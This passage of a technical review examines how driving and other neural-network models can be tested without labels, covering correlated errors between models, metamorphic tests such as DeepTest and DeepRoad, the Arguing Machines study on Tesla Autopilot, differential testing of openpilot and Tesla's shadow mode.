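Here c_obs is the similarity and c_exp is the similarity expected if the errors were independent. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same images. Two models that are each 90% accurate have a c_exp of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If their similarity is 0.90, κ is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

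If two models have the same error rate e on a two-way decision, comparing them exposes a fraction (1 − e)(1 − κ) of their errors. In the example, that is 0.9 × 0.56, or about half.

Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen standard networks on ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks from the same design family made more similar errors on average, but the overlap between families was also very high. The highest overlap, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. At that level, comparing two equally accurate models on a two-way decision exposes at most about a fifth of each model's errors.

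People made quite different errors from the networks. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the primate visual system. A person is therefore a much more independent check on a network than a second network is, at least for pictures like these.

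### Measurements on language models

Large language models offer a better test of whether separate developers produce independent errors, because they come from many companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Comparing the two models' answers would miss these shared errors.

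| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the HuggingFace leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 7 percentage points more often if they shared a developer and about 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after allowing for these links. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

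Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency in two ways. Their measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas the original counts two models as consistent whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ and comparing them would reveal an error. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a near tie counts differently from a confident choice.

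One study divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to reverse it.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 language models all failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. Each of these questions had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among those options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so on some questions all 37 models gave the same wrong answer.

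Suman Jana, one of DeepXplore's authors, has since studied the problem that the 2017 paper set aside. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of language models judge whether claims were true, and measured how often both accepted a false one. In the notation used earlier, the rate of joint error is

e₁₂ = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

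where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

None of these experiments measured driving models, but they show that separate development is weak evidence of the independent errors that Pei and colleagues assumed. The figures don't transfer to steering, where outputs are continuous and several may be acceptable. To measure joint failure in driving, researchers would need to run several models on the same labelled scenes and publish the result for every scene. Goel and colleagues ask developers of language models to release item-by-item results along with overall scores. Waymo's leaderboard, where human raters have scored several paths in each scene, already has most of what a similar study of planners would need.

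### Why driving models may share mistakes

All sixteen networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared had learned from ImageNet, which may be one reason such different designs made such similar errors. Driving researchers also rely on a few public datasets. If one of these contains hardly any overturned lorries, every model trained on it will have had little chance to learn how to respond to one.

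Models can share errors because developers often start from a network that someone else has already trained. In Kim and colleagues' data, when a model that handles images and text and a related text-only model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Two planners built on one pretrained vision-language model could similarly inherit its errors, even if different teams do the rest of the training.

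**Shared labels.** If the drivers in a dataset habitually cut a corner, steering models trained on it will tend to cut it too, and comparing their output with the recorded steering angles will not reveal the error.

**Sensor limits.** Models that rely on the same camera cannot react to a pedestrian whom it did not capture. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) simulated camera faults and ran several object detectors on the resulting images. Most detectors coped with most scratches and dirt on the lens, but ice and condensation severely affected all of them. The accuracy scores don't show whether the detectors missed the same objects.

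Some scenes would remain difficult even if the models had separate data and sensors, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory assumes. A plausible example is a police officer waving traffic through a red light, because a model has to recognise that the gesture overrides the signal.

### Making the models differ

There is only weak evidence that choosing a reference model with a different design or developer from the model under test is enough to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of language models from the same family with pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share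 rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy affected this share about as much as correlation did, and it varied widely between pairs.

Their formula shows how a reference that differs more from the tested model can take up more of a tester's time without exposing more errors. Suppose a model gets a two-way decision wrong on 500 of 10,000 frames. A false alarm here is a frame on which only the reference is wrong.

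| Reference's error rate | Correlation between errors | Errors exposed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 190 | 190 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 188 | 688 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 380 | 380 |

The reference model in the middle row is less similar to the tested model than the one in the top row, but it is also less accurate. Using it exposes no more errors and more than triples the false alarms. The reference in the bottom row is as accurate as the one in the top row, and its lower correlation with the tested model doubles the number of errors exposed. The number of false alarms also doubles, because the reference makes more of its mistakes on inputs that the tested model gets right.

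Training the models on different data helps somewhat. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, it raised the disagreement rate between two networks by only about four percentage points at almost the same error rate, but both training sets came from the same collection of pictures. Driving data from another country or another type of car would differ more, but the reference model might then follow different traffic rules or expect a different camera position, which would cause other false alarms.

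Another option is to give the models different training goals, as in one of the methods described at the start, which pairs a model that learns from labels with one that learns without them. Geirhos and colleagues cite a study by some of the same researchers that found surprisingly similar errors in image classifiers of these two kinds. A tester shouldn't assume that the errors of such a pair are independent without measuring them.

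The case for using different sensors is the clearest, since ice on a camera lens doesn't affect a lidar unit on the roof. Extra information that a car already records can provide some of the same benefit. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes a system that checks an object detector on unlabelled driving data. It looks for objects that the detector finds in some frames but misses in nearby ones, or finds through only one of two side-by-side cameras. The system found real failures of leading detectors, but it cannot flag an object that the detector never finds. It also raises a false alarm when the detector briefly reports an object that isn't there. Comparing the detector's output with lidar data might reveal a cyclist whom the detector misses in every frame, but the lidar would introduce errors of its own.

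### Checking the frames on which the models agree

Even when models are very different, a tester can estimate how many errors a comparison misses only by labelling a random sample of the frames on which the models agree. The tester cannot infer much about the other frames from ones chosen because they look suspicious.

In the earlier budget example, two models disagreed on 2,000 of 100,000 frames, and the model under test was wrong on 600 of those. It was also wrong on 400 of the 98,000 frames on which the models agreed, but the tester doesn't know that. Suppose a person labels 2,000 of the 98,000 at random and finds 8 errors. The best estimate is 8/2,000 × 98,000 = 392 hidden errors, so the comparison exposed about 600 of the model's 992 errors, or 60%. With only 8 errors found, the true number of hidden errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 170 to 770, which would put the exposed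 share between 44% and 78%.

If the person finds no errors, the sample still puts an upper limit on the error rate. When the true rate is r, the probability of finding no errors in n frames is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. Finding no errors in 3,000 frames therefore shows with 95% confidence that the model is wrong on fewer than one in a thousand of the agreed frames. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million labels, which would defeat the purpose of testing without labelled data.

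Labelling finds more shared errors when it focuses on conditions where they are likely. Suppose 300 of the 400 hidden errors occur in 5,000 frames with a low sun. A random sample of 500 of those frames would contain about 30 errors, compared with about two in a sample of 500 from all the agreed frames. The tester can keep the overall estimate unbiased by sampling each condition separately and weighting the results by how common the condition is. *Failing to Learn* suggests linking detected errors to places on a map. This could identify places, such as tree-lined streets or roads that face the sun, where the models may also share errors that go undetected.

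Software can also rank the cases on which the models agree by how suspicious they look. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples to recognise false claims that two language models had both accepted. Given one such claim and one true claim, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time. This fell to between 64% and 66% on types of data absent from its training, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a ranking can help a tester find more shared mistakes, but estimating how many there are still requires the random sample.

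Testers can also find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave their models pairs of opposite claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. A tester could do the same with driving models by showing them a bend and its mirror image. Two models that steer firmly left on both images must both be wrong on one of them. But if both models steer the wrong way on each image, their answers are still consistent, so the check misses the error.

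If another model does the labelling, its errors may overlap with those of the models under test. Kim and colleagues found that language models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same answer. They recommend calibrating each judge against known correct answers. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate by ten percentage points.

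Networks share far fewer errors with people than with one another, so a person is a better auditor than another network. That advantage disappears if the person sees only the frame that misled the models. If glare has washed out the image, the annotator may miss the same pedestrian the models missed, and will then record the models' agreement as correct. Annotators need more information than the models had, such as the next few seconds of video, a second camera's view or the lidar data.

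## Comparing one model with itself on altered images

A tester who has only one driving model, or who suspects that all the available models share a mistake, can compare a model with itself. The tester alters an image in a way that should have a known effect on the right answer, runs the model on both versions, and checks whether the output changed as expected. This is metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and two colleagues proposed in 1998 for conventional software. For example, a programmer who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still test a sine program by checking that its outputs for 1.234 and −1.234 differ only in sign.

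A typical metamorphic relation for driving is that light fog should not change the steering angle much. If f is the model, x the original image and T(x) the same image with fog added, the relation holds when

|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ τ,

where τ is the tolerance. If the model steers 8 degrees left on the clear image and 1 degree left on the foggy one, a tolerance of 5 degrees flags the pair.

Other relations require the output to change. In the mirror-image check from the previous section, the model should steer by the same amount in the opposite direction. *MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) uses this check to monitor a model while it drives. The paper notes that the check assumes a camera in the middle of the car and doesn't apply to overtaking, which drivers can usually do on one side only.

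If the same range of angles is acceptable for both images, a violation proves much the same as a disagreement between two models. The model may still be right on the original image and wrong only on the altered one. An error on the altered image is worth knowing about if the car could meet the conditions it shows, but it doesn't reveal an error on the original recording.

### DeepTest

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) used a tool called DeepTest to apply the idea to steering models. They tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity challenge. Rambo combines three networks and uses the differences between successive frames. Chauffeur uses the previous 100 frames, and Epoch uses only the current one.

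The tool altered images in nine ways: changing brightness, changing contrast, blurring, shifting, enlarging, slanting, rotating, and adding fog or rain with Photoshop filters. It also searched for combinations of changes that activated new neurons.

Tian and colleagues based the tolerance on each model's usual error. An output on an altered image passed if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where θₜ is the model's angle on the altered image, θ̂ is the human driver's recorded angle for the original, and MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. Chauffeur had a mean squared error of 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so with λ set to 5 its angle could be off by about 14 degrees. Epoch, with an error of 0.10, was allowed about 18 degrees, so the least accurate model had the most room for error.

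This rule compares the steering angle the model predicts for the altered image with the human driver's, so it needs a label, which driving recordings include. It is an accuracy test on altered images that reuses the original labels. Unlike a purely label-free relation, it can detect when a model makes the same large error on the original and altered images.

Some changes also alter the right answer. If a tester rotates an image by 30 degrees, someone has to look at the result to say what the model should do. For the seven simplest changes, Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors only at settings where the model's mean squared error stayed within 0.03 of its original value. This filter excludes unsuitable changes, but it would also exclude a mild blur that made the model fail on a large share of images. They did not apply the filter to fog, rain or combined changes.

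With λ at 5, the tool reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours. The researchers then inspected these themselves and judged 130 to be false positives.

| Image change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Combined changes | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |

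Rambo in fog accounts for 4,112 cases, nearly two thirds of the total, and these may all come from a single weakness. The other totals depend heavily on the tolerance λ. When λ rises from 5 to 10, the count falls from 741 to 63 for rain and from 330 to 3 for simple changes, while fog still produces 2,801.

Only 2% of the reports were false positives, but the tool's developers made that judgement themselves and describe it as subjective and approximate. A tolerance of 12 degrees or more would also have removed most harmless differences before anyone reviewed them.

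The team then retrained Epoch on its original data plus two thirds of a set of foggy and rainy images, and tested it on the remaining third. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and from 0.10 to 0.09 on unaltered images. Because the split was random, the test images came from the same recording as the new training images and had the same artificial weather, so the result doesn't show that Epoch would steer better in real rain.

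Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, retrained a model similar to DAVE-2 on artificially altered images and let it steer a full-size Volkswagen on a public street. The retrained model drove better in real disturbances such as rain and glare, and as well as before in ordinary conditions.

### More realistic weather

*DeepRoad* criticizes DeepTest for simulating rain by drawing lines over the image, and fog by dimming the image and mixing in a smoke effect. When a model fails on such images, it is hard to tell whether the model or the test is at fault. DeepRoad's method generates more realistic weather, and it needs no labels because it compares each model only with itself.

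At a tolerance of 10 degrees, the method found 5,279 inconsistencies in generated rain for Autumn, 710 for Chauffeur and 656 for Rwightman. Rwightman was the most consistent of the three, although Autumn and Chauffeur had finished above it in the Udacity challenge. Accuracy on sunny recordings was therefore a poor predictor of stability in bad weather. Autumn's design may explain part of the gap, because it uses the apparent motion between frames, and a generator that alters each frame separately could easily distort that motion.

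These counts don't show how many inconsistencies would lead to a crash. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) used driving-simulator recordings whose outcomes were already known. They altered the frames with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that follows written instructions, and checked whether a DAVE-2 model's output stayed within a tolerance. One relation changed the background, another added snow and a third narrowed the lane.

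The snow relation did best, warning of 141 of 196 crashes (72%) and raising 72 false alarms. In the same comparison, DeepRoad's method warned of 44 crashes and raised 250 false alarms. About two thirds of the snow relation's warnings were therefore correct, compared with 15% of DeepRoad's.

However, the new method was tested on only 480 stretches of normal driving, compared with about 3,900 for DeepRoad. The new method's false-alarm rate was higher, at 15% compared with 6%. At that higher rate, 3,900 normal stretches would have produced about 585 false alarms, and only about one warning in five would have been correct. The new method caught three times as many crashes, but a more sensitive threshold may explain some of that difference.

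On a real car, the size of an inconsistency was a poor predictor of how dangerous it was. Lambertenghi and colleagues first measured how much each image change altered their model's steering on a recording, then applied the same changes to the live camera images as the car drove at 20 kilometres per hour. Artificial raindrops changed the steering on the recording more than three times as much as a blur that imitates frosted glass. But the car completed its route with the heaviest raindrops, and the blur made it oversteer and fail at the three highest of five strengths. An average can also hide brief, large errors. A change in white balance hardly affected the mean squared difference in steering, but on at least one frame it moved the steering command by about a sixth of a turn of the wheel.

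### Four cases

Suppose two models, A and B, receive an image of a left-hand bend where any steering angle from 5 to 11 degrees left is acceptable, with or without light fog. The tester uses a tolerance of 5 degrees for both methods. In the table, L means left and R means right, and each cell gives the angle on the clear image, then on the foggy one.

| Case | Model A | Model B | Comparing A with B on the clear image | Comparing each model with itself |
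|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is wrong on the clear image | 6 R, 5 R | 8 L, 8 L | Flagged | Missed |
| Both are wrong and unstable | 6 R, 2 L | 5 R, 3 L | Missed | Flagged |
| Both are wrong and stable | 6 R, 6 R | 5 R, 5 R | Missed | Missed |
| Both are right but differ | 5 L, 6 L | 11 L, 10 L | False alarm | No flag |

Only model A is wrong here. The two models' steering angles differ by 14 degrees, so comparing them flags the image. Fog changes A's angle by only 1 degree, so the metamorphic relation holds and misses the error. If fog had made A turn left, both methods would have flagged the image.

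**Both models are wrong and unstable.** The models' steering angles differ by 1 degree on the clear image, so comparing them there doesn't reveal the problem. Each model's angle changes by 8 degrees in fog, which is more than the width of the acceptable range, so each model must be wrong on at least one of the two images. The models still differ by only 1 degree in fog, so comparing them on the foggy image doesn't reveal the problem either. It would have if they had reacted differently to the fog.

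When both models are wrong but stable, and none of their outputs differ by more than 1 degree, neither method can find the error. Finding it requires a label, a person or another independent source of information.

Both models steer acceptably, but their angles differ by 6 degrees, which exceeds the tolerance, so comparing them raises a false alarm. Each model's angle changes by only 1 degree in fog, so the metamorphic relation correctly raises no flag. Metamorphic testing can also raise false alarms. If A had steered 5 degrees left on the clear image and 11 degrees left in fog, the relation would have flagged the change even though both angles are acceptable.

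The first two cases are a reason to use both methods. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) presents CoCoMagic, a tool that combines them.

Ayerdi and colleagues compared the two ideas on real failures of a DAVE-2 model in a simulator and a small rover that follows a track marked with coloured tape. One monitor checked metamorphic relations. Another ran ten networks with the same design but different starting weights, and used the spread of their outputs as a warning.

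The metamorphic monitor identified up to 65% of the rover's failures caused by outside conditions, and all of those caused by faulty training. For the simulated car, the best figures were 54% and 88%. Overall, it did at least as well as the ten networks. But networks with the same design and data probably share many errors, so the result may not hold against a more independent set of models.

### Who writes the relations

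Someone has to decide which changes to an image should not change the correct output, and that decision can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues expect the model's output to stay about the same when they add snow, and this was their most successful relation. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) excludes snow from its tests because a slippery road can require a different steering angle even if its shape hasn't changed. Both positions are defensible, because the same angle is still correct in a simulator that changes only the picture and not the tyres' grip, but it may not be on a real snowy road.

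In the doctoral thesis *Validating Autonomous Driving*, Zhang (2025) concludes that metamorphic testing still depends heavily on human knowledge. If the tester has only guessed that a relation should hold, a violation may reflect the tester's misunderstanding of the system rather than a defect.

Language models can now do much of the work of writing the relations used in these tests. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used several language models to turn 110 German and Californian traffic rules into relations of the form "given this road, when this appears, the car should do that". Three experts rated the relations and judged them correct readings of the rules in more than 93% of their ratings.

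A relation can interpret a traffic rule correctly and still be wrong for a particular scene. One relation required the car to slow down when the tester added a 50 km/h sign, which makes no sense if the car is already driving at 40. Another required the car to keep its speed when a green light appeared, so a stationary car would have to remain stopped. Liang and colleagues try to avoid this by having a language model match each relation to suitable scenes, such as those where the car is above the speed limit.

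They then asked 15 licensed drivers whether the tested models' reactions were reasonable in 118 altered scenes. The drivers' judgments matched the relations' results in 66.2% of cases. In 14.8%, the relation flagged a reaction that the drivers considered reasonable, and in 19% it passed one that they considered unreasonable. About a third of the reported violations were false alarms by the drivers' standards, though the drivers often disagreed with one another (their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

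In one false alarm, a model kept its speed after the tool added snow, and the drivers thought the conditions safe enough. In one missed violation, the model slowed down after the tool added a red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop.

### Models that are consistently wrong

Even when a relation is true, satisfying it is only a minimum requirement. A model that outputs zero degrees for every image passes the fog and rain tests, and it passes the mirror-image test because reversing a zero angle leaves it unchanged. Such a model would leave the road at the first bend, and comparing it with almost any working model would expose the fault immediately. A metamorphic test would need a relation that requires a definite change in the output.

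Retraining can make a consistent error harder to find. If the drivers in a dataset cut a corner, a model trained on their recordings may cut it too in clear weather but steer erratically in fog, and the fog test will flag the difference. If developers then retrain the model on foggy copies of the same frames with the same recorded steering angles, it may learn to cut the corner in fog as well, and the test will miss the error.

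## Comparing systems on recorded and live road driving

Researchers and car companies also compare driving systems on ordinary driving, without altering the scenes. Recorded scenes are known to be realistic, and the recording includes what the driver did next. If a driver-assistance system was steering, the recording may also include a disengagement, when control passes back to the driver. Disengagements are a rough substitute for labels, because drivers often take over when they dislike what the system is doing.

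### Two classifiers and a human supervisor

In *Arguing Machines* (2019), Fridman, Ding and colleagues proposed a way to supervise a system whose inner workings are hidden, such as a commercial autopilot. A second system, trained for the same task, runs beside it. If the two systems' outputs differ by more than a set threshold, a person makes the decision.

The MIT researchers first tried this on two ImageNet classifiers, where labels let them count the errors. ResNet-50, the system under supervision, and VGG-16, the second system, gave different answers on 11,645 of 50,000 images, or 23.3%. ResNet-50 was wrong on 62.4% of those images (the precision), and they accounted for 57.6% of all its errors (the recall).

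ResNet-50's error rate was 25.2% and VGG-16's was 29.0%. These figures are enough to work out the full breakdown using the earlier formula for disagreement between models with more than two possible answers.

| Outcome | Share of images | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% | No |
| Only ResNet-50 wrong | 5.0% | Yes |
| Only VGG-16 wrong | 8.8% | Yes |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 9.5% | Yes |
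| Both wrong, with the same answer | 10.7% | No |

If a person correctly labels every flagged image, ResNet-50's error rate falls from 25.2% to 10.7%. Checking the same number of randomly chosen images would lower it only to 19.3%. A person is needed because VGG-16 is right on only about a third of the flagged images that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Using VGG-16's answer for every flagged image would correct errors on 5.0% of all images but introduce errors on 8.8%.

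Fridman and colleagues also scored the classifiers by a more lenient rule, which counts a classifier as right if the correct class is among its five best guesses. Under this rule, ResNet-50 was wrong on only 22.2% of the same flagged images. Steering is closer to this lenient test than to the strict one, because several angles are often acceptable.

### Tesla's Autopilot and a second steering network

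In the driving experiment, the supervised system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which used vision technology from the supplier Mobileye. The researchers couldn't inspect its software, but they could record its steering. They used 420 hours of Autopilot driving from 16 Teslas, about 45 million video frames.

The second system was a network similar to DAVE-2, but its input was three difference images instead of a single colour frame. The team made each image by subtracting frames a third of a second apart, so the three together showed how the view had changed over the past second. Of the five kinds of input the team tried, the network predicted the steering angle most accurately with this one.

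Most of the recorded driving was nearly straight, so a network trained on all of it would have learned to favour small steering angles. The team therefore selected frames evenly across angles from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right. This left about 100,000 frames for training and 50,000 for checking the network's predictions.

To compare the two systems, the researchers divided each steering angle by 10 degrees and cut off anything outside the range from −1 to 1. They then added up the differences over one second of video, or 30 frames:

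S = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₃₀ − b₃₀|,

where aᵢ is Autopilot's adjusted angle on frame i and bᵢ is the network's. They flagged the second if S exceeded a threshold, and a threshold of 10 worked best. Two systems reach that score if they differ by 3.3 degrees for the whole second, or by 10 degrees for a third of it.

These are probably steering-wheel angles, so a gap of 3.3 degrees would be only about 0.2 degrees at the front wheels. By the earlier formula, two cars whose steering differed by this much at motorway speed would be about 60 centimetres apart after one second.

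The score can miss differences between the two systems in sharper bends. If Autopilot steers 12 degrees left and the network steers 40, the cut-off turns both angles into 1, so the score shows no difference. Fridman and colleagues don't specify whether they ignored the sign of each difference, as the formula above does. If they kept the sign, a difference to the left would cancel an equal difference to the right later in the same second.

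The recordings contained 6,500 disengagements, some started by the driver and others by Autopilot. The researchers defined a disengagement period as the five seconds before the handover and the one second after it. They used the score to classify seconds as inside or outside these periods, with 90.4% accuracy.

### What the 90.4% measures

The paper describes its 90.4% figure in two ways. According to the abstract, the system predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that people had labelled as challenging. That would be the recall for a selected group of events, which would not measure false alarms. According to the body, 90.4% is the accuracy on one-second windows, with an average error rate of 9.6%, and the test treated all disengagements as difficult cases. The body describes no labelling by people, so its account is the better guide to what the experiment measured.

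The accuracy also depends on how the researchers chose the windows. They sampled evenly from periods with and without disengagements, although disengagements fill only a small part of real driving. If all 6,500 events fall within the 420 hours and no periods overlap, they take up

6,500 × 6 = 39,000 seconds out of 420 × 3,600 = 1,512,000 seconds,

or about 2.6% of the time. Suppose the detector misses 9.6% of the seconds in that 2.6% and wrongly flags 9.6% of the rest. The share of flagged seconds that belong to a disengagement period is then

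(0.904 × 0.026) / (0.904 × 0.026 + 0.096 × 0.974) ≈ 0.20.

Four out of five flagged seconds would be false alarms. At this rate, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 97.4% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure for events this rare.

The 9.6% is an average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, which may differ. The table shows how the result would change if they did.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Hours flagged out of 420 | Share of flagged time in disengagement periods |
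|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 14.2% | 30 | 31% |
| 9.6% | 9.6% | 49 | 20% |
| 14.2% | 5.0% | 68 | 15% |

Even the middle row would help someone search recordings for difficult driving. Its flagged time contains nearly eight times as many disengagement seconds per hour as the recordings overall, and a reviewer could watch 49 hours instead of 420. There would also be fewer separate false alarms than false-alarm seconds, because neighbouring seconds often trigger together.

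The evidence that the detector predicts trouble is weaker. The last second of each disengagement period comes after the handover, when a person is steering. The second network has learned to steer like Autopilot, so a gap at that point may show only that people steer differently. A driver who takes over by turning the wheel may also create a gap just before the handover. The paper gives no separate result for the earlier seconds, when a warning would be useful.

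Disengagements are also an imperfect sign of error. On the same assumption about the 420 hours, one occurred about every four minutes. Fridman and colleagues treat each as a scene a human could handle better, but drivers also take over for ordinary reasons, such as leaving a motorway. A driver who isn't paying attention may also miss a real mistake.

### A reference that learned from the system it checks

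The second network was trained with Autopilot's steering angles as labels, although the paper describes it as independently trained. It therefore learned how Autopilot usually steers in a given scene. A disagreement between the two means either that Autopilot is steering unusually for the scene or that the network has failed to copy it.

Such a comparison can reveal erratic behaviour. If Autopilot normally holds the centre of the lane but swerves at a worn marking, the network may still predict the usual angle, which would raise the score. But if Autopilot always drives too close to the kerb on one kind of bend, the network will learn to do the same. The comparison would not reveal that mistake, even though the network has a different design and its own camera.

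Fridman and colleagues trusted these labels because Autopilot left its lane only during automatic lane changes and around disengagements, so most of the recorded steering had kept the car in its lane. The recordings are therefore a reasonable standard for ordinary lane keeping, but not for the rare scenes that a tester most wants to find.

The network's input may weaken the comparison further. The view shifts sideways when the car turns, so differences between frames reveal how it has been turning. A network can predict the current steering angle partly by continuing that recent movement, relying less on the road ahead. If Autopilot gradually starts to steer the wrong way, the network may follow it. The paper reports that using several frames as input improved accuracy, but not how much of the improvement came from this shortcut.

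A reference model trained on human steering on the same roads would be more independent, but it would also disagree with Autopilot more often. Some of those disagreements would be differences in driving style. For example, an automated system may hold the centre of a lane more strictly than people do.

### The trial in a car

The researchers also installed the system in a Tesla Model S. A small Nvidia computer ran the neural network on video from a dashboard camera, while a connection to the car's internal network supplied the actual steering angle. A 23-inch screen over the centre console showed both angles, along with a warning when they differed greatly. The delay from camera to screen was under 200 milliseconds.

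During a demonstration in evening rush-hour traffic, the system appeared to work reliably and warned the driver of difficult situations several times. Fridman and colleagues don't report how many warnings were false or how many difficult situations the system missed. The trial shows that a car can run the comparison in real time, but not that the warnings make driving safer.

With the threshold from the recorded test and a false-alarm rate of 9.6%, the warning would be on needlessly for more than five minutes of every hour. Drivers might soon ignore it. A reviewer at a desk can tolerate far more false alarms, because watching an extra second of video takes little time and distracts no driver.

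### Five versions of one driver-assistance system

In *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs*, Woodlief, Hildebrandt and Elbaum (2025) used their tool DiffTest4AV to compare five versions of openpilot on three image datasets. Openpilot is comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, which keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed.

Woodlief and colleagues designed DiffTest4AV around three difficulties of testing driving systems. Many outputs may be acceptable for the same input, there are far more rare scenes than anyone can test, and an error usually has to last for some time before it affects the car. The tool uses statistical analysis to find meaningful differences in behaviour, ranks them by severity, and looks for errors that persist over a sequence. The researchers report that it can detect severe, long-lasting failures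 with high confidence.

A tester might want to filter disagreements by their size relative to the spread of the other versions, by the car's speed, and by how long they last. Suppose four versions steer between 1.9 and 2.2 degrees left on some frame, and the fifth steers 0.5 degrees left. The fifth is far outside the spread of the others, so the difference is unlikely to be ordinary variation. A gap of about 1.5 degrees is much more severe at motorway speed than in a car park, but if it vanishes on the next frame, the car's course will hardly have changed.

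A difference between two versions that persists over many frames is better evidence that the difference would affect the car than that either version is wrong. Harmless differences can persist too, because neighbouring frames look nearly the same, and a version that chooses a different acceptable path on one frame will probably choose it on the next. If harmless differences instead appeared independently on 5% of frames, ten in a row would almost never occur by chance. On a wide road, two versions could follow different but equally safe lines for several seconds, and the difference would pass a filter meant to keep only persistent ones.

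Unlike *Arguing Machines*, this approach doesn't need disengagements, so a tester can use images from cars that never ran openpilot. Those images may come from cameras with a different position or field of view, and the versions may disagree because they handle that difference differently. This is a real risk for openpilot. Its developers have four times made the software pad images to the network's input size differently in driving than in training, and each mismatch made the outputs worse.

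### Tesla's shadow mode

In shadow mode, driving software runs in a car without controlling it, and the car compares the software's intended actions with the human driver's, which serve as the reference. Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, a copy of a post Tesla published in September 2016, describes an early use of the idea for braking.

Radar reflects strongly off overhead signs and bridges, and software may mistake them for obstacles. Tesla planned to let its cars record the positions of such objects without reacting to them. Each car would record when the software would have braked, compare this with what the driver did and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless objects. The cars would begin to brake mildly once the data showed that false braking would be rare. ITPro's *How Tesla's Autopilot radar will now learn from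 human drivers* quotes Tesla's warning that unnecessary braking could cause injury.

A driver who passes under a bridge without braking provides a good label for that bridge at that moment. The label is less reliable later, because a lorry might stop under the same bridge. The software still has to distinguish the bridge from a stopped lorry, and a comparison in which nearly every car passes safely contains few real obstacles.

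Teslarati reported in 2016 that new Teslas would record when Autopilot would have acted and compare those occasions with the human driving. *Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode* (Evans, 2018) describes a letter in which Tesla told California's vehicle regulator that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing autonomous technology this way during normal driving. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) describes a presentation by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, in which shadow mode was a step in developing retrained networks.

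Comparing the software with drivers across a fleet is attractive because the fleet covers so many miles. Brad Ideas' *Tesla's simulator is not that important to them, they say*, a commentary on the same event, put the fleet at 400,000 cars. If each drove 30 miles a day, the fleet would cover 12 million miles, and an event that happens once in a million miles would occur about twelve times a day. But if the software and the drivers disagreed once every ten miles, there would be 1.2 million disagreements a day. No company could have people inspect them all, so the car has to select which ones to upload.

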